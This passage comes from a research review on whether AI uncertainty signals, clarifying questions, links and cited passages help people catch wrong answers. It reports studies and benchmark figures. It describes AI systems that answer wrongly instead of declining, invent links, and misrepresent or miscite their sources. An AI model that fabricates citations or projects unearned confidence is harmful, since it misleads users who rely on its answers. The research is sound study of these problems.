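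This comparison is tentative. The breakdown for people who saw no uncertainty averages about 30%, below the 34% that the paper reports for the same group overall. The difference between right and wrong answers was significant for people with the diagram but not for people without it, but this doesn't show that the two groups differed. People may also search more on wrong answers because some of them look odd.

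It's unclear whether the bar for the whole answer had a similar effect. People who saw it reported using their own web search for 40% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a significant difference. But the gap was nearly as large among people who saw no uncertainty, who reported 48% and 57%. The bar didn't significantly change the total amount of checking.

None of the three designs improved accuracy. Even checking the right part of an answer helps only if the check reveals the error, and these questions were hard to settle. One participant described searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. The model's uncertainty figures may also have been poor, because the researchers did not select answers for which the figures were accurate, and models are often overconfident. The designs also differed in display as well as level of detail, and the shading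 used word probabilities while the diagram and the bar used percentages the model generated when asked.

### What people take "confident" to mean

People need to know what a confidence rating measures to use it properly. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study partly carried out at Meta, eight AI users interpreted a percentage in several incompatible ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One interviewee thought the system had already verified a very confident answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

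Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people in the United States who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, solving a simple physics problem or taking the blood-pressure drug labetalol. One wrong answer advised watering the plant every day, although the soil should dry out between waterings. Most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right.

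On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62. They rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence levels were arbitrary, but they affected ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. It made little difference whether confidence was shown as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a phrase in the text.

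Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer had a significant effect on trust. Trust rose by about 0.5 points on a five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 when it was wrong. It fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards low confidence. That would protect trust, but too many low ratings would lead people to check right answers, as in the invented case where every answer carries a warning.

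The experiment measured opinions of a single screenshot, so participants could not check anything. In a separate survey of 1,000 US AI users, 96% said they verified AI answers at least sometimes. They mostly reported looking for more information online or reviewing the AI's sources, and asking the AI about its confidence was among the least common methods. People may overstate how much they check, since about a third of the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never opened an ordinary web page.

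### Questions before the answer

AI assistants may also be unsure what the user wants, and they increasingly ask questions before answering. This can produce a more suitable answer, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that it also made people less careful with the answer.

The study's 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. A brief on the screen listed three requirements, for instance that the lock be installed within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves. Everyone then received one recommendation for each decision. Two of the three recommendations contained a planted error that broke a listed requirement, such as a two-week wait for the lock.

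| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

It was partly reasonable for people to accept more of the correct recommendations, because the assistant had tailored them to their preferences. They had no such reason to accept more of the flawed ones, since they could have found every error by comparing the text with the brief beside it. They missed errors more often in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those flawed recommendations, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere.

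Zheng and colleagues think that answering an assistant's questions makes people feel understood, and so see less need to check its answer closely. Someone who has discussed how to install the lock may assume that the assistant has also dealt with the deadline. People who answered questions didn't report more trust in the assistant overall, so the feeling was specific to the conversation.

The figures can't be used to measure accuracy, because people could ask for changes to a correct recommendation as a matter of taste. The experiment also didn't involve doubt about facts. But its results are a reason not to assume that every sign of uncertainty makes people more careful, especially when the conversation seems to have resolved the uncertainty.

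### Whether current models know when to hold back

All these designs need a model that can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong and indicate this. In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that the language models of the time rarely expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. Models have since improved at this, but unevenly.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests this with hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering only in part. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 / 40 = 25%. Despite its name, the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

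Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The company's announcements from the same season give much higher rates for two rival models at maximum effort: 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026).

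For two of these models, the rate can be combined with the test's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net score is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Approximate results per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 17 |
| Declined or partly answered | 37 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives somewhat more right answers than Carbon, but more than three times as many wrong ones. Leaving out partial answers, about 7% of Carbon's answers to these questions are wrong, compared with 21% of Opus's. Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who checks nothing, though someone who checks everything might prefer Opus. The questions are deliberately hard, so both should have lower error rates in everyday use.

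A low rate doesn't show that a model can answer the questions correctly, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the results page, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The best models now combine knowledge with some restraint. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question. OpenAI's models have also become more restrained. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92%. The 51% can't be compared directly with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

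Other companies use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours. Both figures are so far below 51% for the same model that they must measure something else, and a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures might conclude that the model's answers hardly needed checking.

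Declining is also only one way to express uncertainty, and the test doesn't measure whether models say "I'm not sure" at the right moments. Kim and colleagues' results show roughly when each response would help people most. If people whose chatbot declines to answer do as well as those who had no AI, declining is better than answering with first-person doubt when the answer has less than about a 53% chance of being right. Between 53% and 74%, first-person doubt works best, and above 74%, a plain answer does.

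These thresholds depend on how well people can search for themselves. In that experiment, people without AI correctly answered 65% of the questions that the AI got wrong. If they had answered only 45% correctly, a doubtful answer would have been better than none, whatever its chance of being right. To apply these thresholds, a model would have to distinguish an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with an 80% chance, which is harder than declining to answer when it has no basis for an answer.

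## AI answers that point to sources

Unlike expressions of uncertainty, links can help even if the AI system can't tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, because a reader can open the page and see whether it supports the answer. A link makes checking easier, since the reader no longer has to find a page, and this should help people reject wrong answers. But a link can also make an answer look as if somebody has already checked it, which should make people accept more answers, right or wrong.

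### Watching people use ChatGPT's links

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person thought aloud while answering three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They could open any links ChatGPT gave but could not search the web themselves.

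ChatGPT's first answer was right 34 of 48 times, and people ended up agreeing with 33 of those answers. It was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with 9 of those answers. They then tried the questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Their final answer stayed the same 44 of 47 times, but their confidence rose 19 times and fell 8 times.

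The links were more useful than the follow-up questions. When ChatGPT was wrong and people checked its links, they reached the right answer seven times and kept the wrong one four times. One person had accepted ChatGPT's figure for the grains of rice on a Go board, then learned from a source that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size. These numbers are very small. People also checked the links 64% of the time when they had any, probably because a researcher was watching.

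### Testing links and explanations separately

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 US adults and registered their plans in advance. Each person answered eight hard two-choice questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. Everyone saw each combination twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, even when the answer was wrong.

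| What came with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 5.47 |
| Links | 73% | 32% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% | 5.61 |

Explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Links led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. There is good evidence that links affected the two kinds of answer differently (p = 0.002), but the rise from 67% to 73% could be chance. People's accuracy was very low when the AI was wrong, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.

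Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation with links and one without. Adding links raised accuracy by about 2 points when the AI was right and 6 when it was wrong. Showing only the links would help people catch more errors, but would also make them reject more right answers. On these figures, links alone are better than links with an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time.

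When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links also raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.43, although they still got about two-thirds of those questions wrong. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%.

Most people gained that confidence without opening a link. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and overall, participants opened a link for only 26% of the answers that had any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't and about 20% when there were no links. Some of this difference may be because careful people open more links.

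The 37% is still low, since people who opened a page that was probably accurate gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time. One possible reason is that a link to a whole web page leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence, though the researchers didn't record what people read.

### When the explanation contradicts itself

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Readers could catch this error without opening a link.

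People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, so the three questions may also have differed in other ways. People who accepted an answer despite a contradictory explanation either missed the contradiction or didn't think it mattered.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, though they did not test this. Such software would not help with an explanation that is consistently wrong.

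### Trust in answers with bad links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. In spring 2024, they showed nine answers from an early version of Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people, chosen to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. The questions included whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same wording, but only some people saw links.

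Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A stricter test, which reshuffled people between groups, gives p = 0.03.

In the group that saw links, the researchers sometimes replaced one good link with a bad one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid or invented. But they never tested answers in which every link was bad, and people who didn't click could hardly have noticed the one that was. In five of the seven answers tested, the bad link was broken. In the other two it led to an irrelevant page, and the estimate for those two is too imprecise to rule out a fall in trust larger than the gain from having links.

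The same experiment tested coloured highlighting, which lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Some answers had only orange marks, for low confidence, and others had both orange and green, for high confidence. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points below those with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the fall came from the orange-only answers. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowered trust whether it showed high or low confidence, but the experiment can't support that conclusion because no answer had only green marks.

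The researchers marked a statement green if it had a valid reference and orange if they had found conflicting evidence online. The colours weren't based on the model's own confidence. The researchers told participants that the colours showed whether Google had found similar content, so it was sensible for participants to trust the orange answers less.

Differences in what the two experiments tested help reconcile their results. Kim and colleagues varied whether the answer was right and kept the links good, while Li and Aral kept the answer the same and varied the quality of one link. In both, people thought better of an answer that had links. Kim and colleagues also measured whether people accepted wrong answers, and found that they accepted fewer when the answers had good links. Li and Aral measured only trust, and people were not mistaken to trust an answer slightly more if it deserved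 that trust.

Neither experiment tested a wrong answer in which every link was dead, irrelevant or led to the same error. These links would still make the answer look checked, but readers who opened them would not find the correct answer. Kim and colleagues suspect that such links could do harm. How often they do harm depends on how often real systems produce them.

### Search results beside the answer

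A system can also put evidence next to its answer, where people see it without opening anything. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, had 560 people in the United States rate the accuracy of nine AI answers each. Three answers were right, three slightly wrong and three badly wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw pictures of the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a Google search using a query the researchers had typed in, which participants could change.

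| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | No search results | Three fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly wrong answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Fixed search results and results people found themselves lowered ratings of wrong answers by about the same amount. Only people who searched for themselves also gave right answers higher ratings, and they were the most confident in their judgements. Both kinds of results contained a correct answer about 91% of the time, so better information doesn't explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious of evidence an AI system supplies for its own answer, but accept evidence it supplies against that answer.

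Slightly wrong answers still scored above the midpoint of the scale in every group. The results limited how wrong people could be but didn't show them which detail to check.

Searching therefore helped people spot errors in this experiment, unlike in Aslett and colleagues' experiments with new false stories. Correct answers were easy to find, and the search bar already contained a query, so people didn't need to borrow words from a false claim. But people in the third group had to search, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen to.

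People also rated the AI system as a whole, giving it 3.55 out of 5 without search results and about 3.34 with them. Companies that help users catch errors may therefore make their product look worse.

### The document, the passage or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check an answer against a known document. Their 162 participants reviewed details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of them were planted errors. One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. A third saw an explanation written by a language model.

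The researchers report overall accuracy and how often people accepted the AI's answers. Readers can use these figures to estimate how people treated right and wrong answers.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
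| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The passages saved more than a quarter of the time, and the small difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Reading the explanation was faster still, but people who read it missed more than half of the errors. They were about as confident in their judgements as the other groups, and they gave the AI that had extracted the facts a higher trust rating (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article and 4.3 for people with passages).

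This matches Si and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia claims, in which people also caught more errors when shown passages than when shown an explanation. However, Irons and colleagues' instructions made their explanations look more trustworthy than they were. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had told the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. Explanations from a model that had checked the answers might have misled people less.

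But people who saw the passages also rejected more right answers. Suppose the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way. Out of 100 answers, people with passages would catch four of the five errors but reject about 15 right answers, while people with explanations would catch two errors and reject two right answers. In ordinary use, someone who doubts an answer after reading the passages could open the full document before rejecting it, but this experiment didn't allow that.

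The full article was most useful for complicated answers. For short facts, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08). Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary of an article draws on.

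### Whether the cited page supports the claim

All of these aids depend on the source containing the answer. An early test of AI search tools found that they often had trouble even identifying a source. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked each for the headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original in the first three results. When the tools could not find the article, they tended to guess, and some invented links or cited copies on other sites. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones.

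Tracing a quotation is an unusual task, and those tools are now old. European public broadcasters later tested AI assistants with ordinary questions about the news. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report a much larger and more recent test in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance to ten models that search the web. The questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They collected the cited pages and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, compare each of 761,495 citations with its page. Its judgments agreed well with human readers' on samples of 200.

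About 31% of the citations misrepresented their source. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. The share of bad citations ranged from 12% for a Claude Haiku model to 45% for the worst model. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support. In audits of Google's AI Overviews, the share ranged from 11% to 43%.

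A cited page can also support the claim but be an unsuitable source, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question. A reader who checks only that the page matches the claim would miss this problem. Seo and colleagues judged 27% of citations unsuitable. GPT-5 seldom cited unsuitable sources (8%), but it misrepresented its sources in 42% of citations. The Claude Haiku model represented its sources much more accurately, but 30% of them were unsuitable.

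The researchers could not retrieve about four in ten of the cited pages, mostly because forums and similar sites blocked their software. They argue that their failure rates are therefore underestimates. That is plausible for how often models cite unsuitable sources, but there is less reason to think that models misrepresent forum posts more often than other pages.

They also reached the models through companies' interfaces for software developers, and a company's own chatbot may search differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that a small GPT-5.4 model used in this way cited 31 websites in total, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. The small model searched the web for only half the requests and answered the rest in full, with no links for a reader to check.

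Checking an AI answer requires reading the pages it links to, not just counting the links. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about that day's BBC news and told them to cite any sources they used. How often a chatbot cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. Some cited pages may also not be independent evidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used detection software on pages cited by four AI search engines and classified about 16% as AI-generated. Such a page can be accurate, but it can also repeat the mistake the reader is trying to check.

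Bad links make a failed check harder to interpret. In an invented example, an AI gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. The linked page supports 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones fail the check.

| What the reader finds | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page supports the answer | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| The page does not support it | 18 | 8 | 31% |

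Opening the link is worthwhile because finding support for the answer there cuts the chance of error from 10% to about 3%. Finding no support roughly triples the chance of error but doesn't prove the answer wrong, since links also fail to support some right answers. The answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the reader needs to look elsewhere before rejecting it.

### Putting the passage beside the claim

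The most useful pointer is probably the exact passage from a page that supports the claim, shown next to that claim. Passages worked well in Irons and colleagues' experiment, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants usually didn't open links to whole pages. Warren and colleagues' interviewees said sources were important to them but complained about the effort of checking them.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a design that makes it easier to check an AI's claims against their sources in small steps. A reader can unfold an excerpt from a cited paper beside the AI's claim, then follow that excerpt's own citations to the evidence behind it without leaving the page. In a laboratory study, people who used it wrote substantially better revisions of the AI's claims than people who used a chatbot that could discuss the papers, with about the same effort. But participants had to revise the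 claims, and a casual reader may never unfold an excerpt.

The idea also works for claims that come from data instead of a web page. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that, in experiments, people who could see the steps and results of the analysis behind each claim rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect ones as less accurate, than people who had no explanation. People who could see only the code were worse at doubting incorrect claims, presumably because few of them could read it.

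A passage shown beside a claim could still mislead if the claim didn't come from it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss on the internals of a model that answers from retrieved pages. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage. So a designer who asks the model for a quotation can't assume that the answer came from it. Software can expose an invented quotation by checking whether the quoted words appear on the page. A reader or another model has to judge whether those words support the claim, and either may need the surrounding text, so the passage should also link to the full page.
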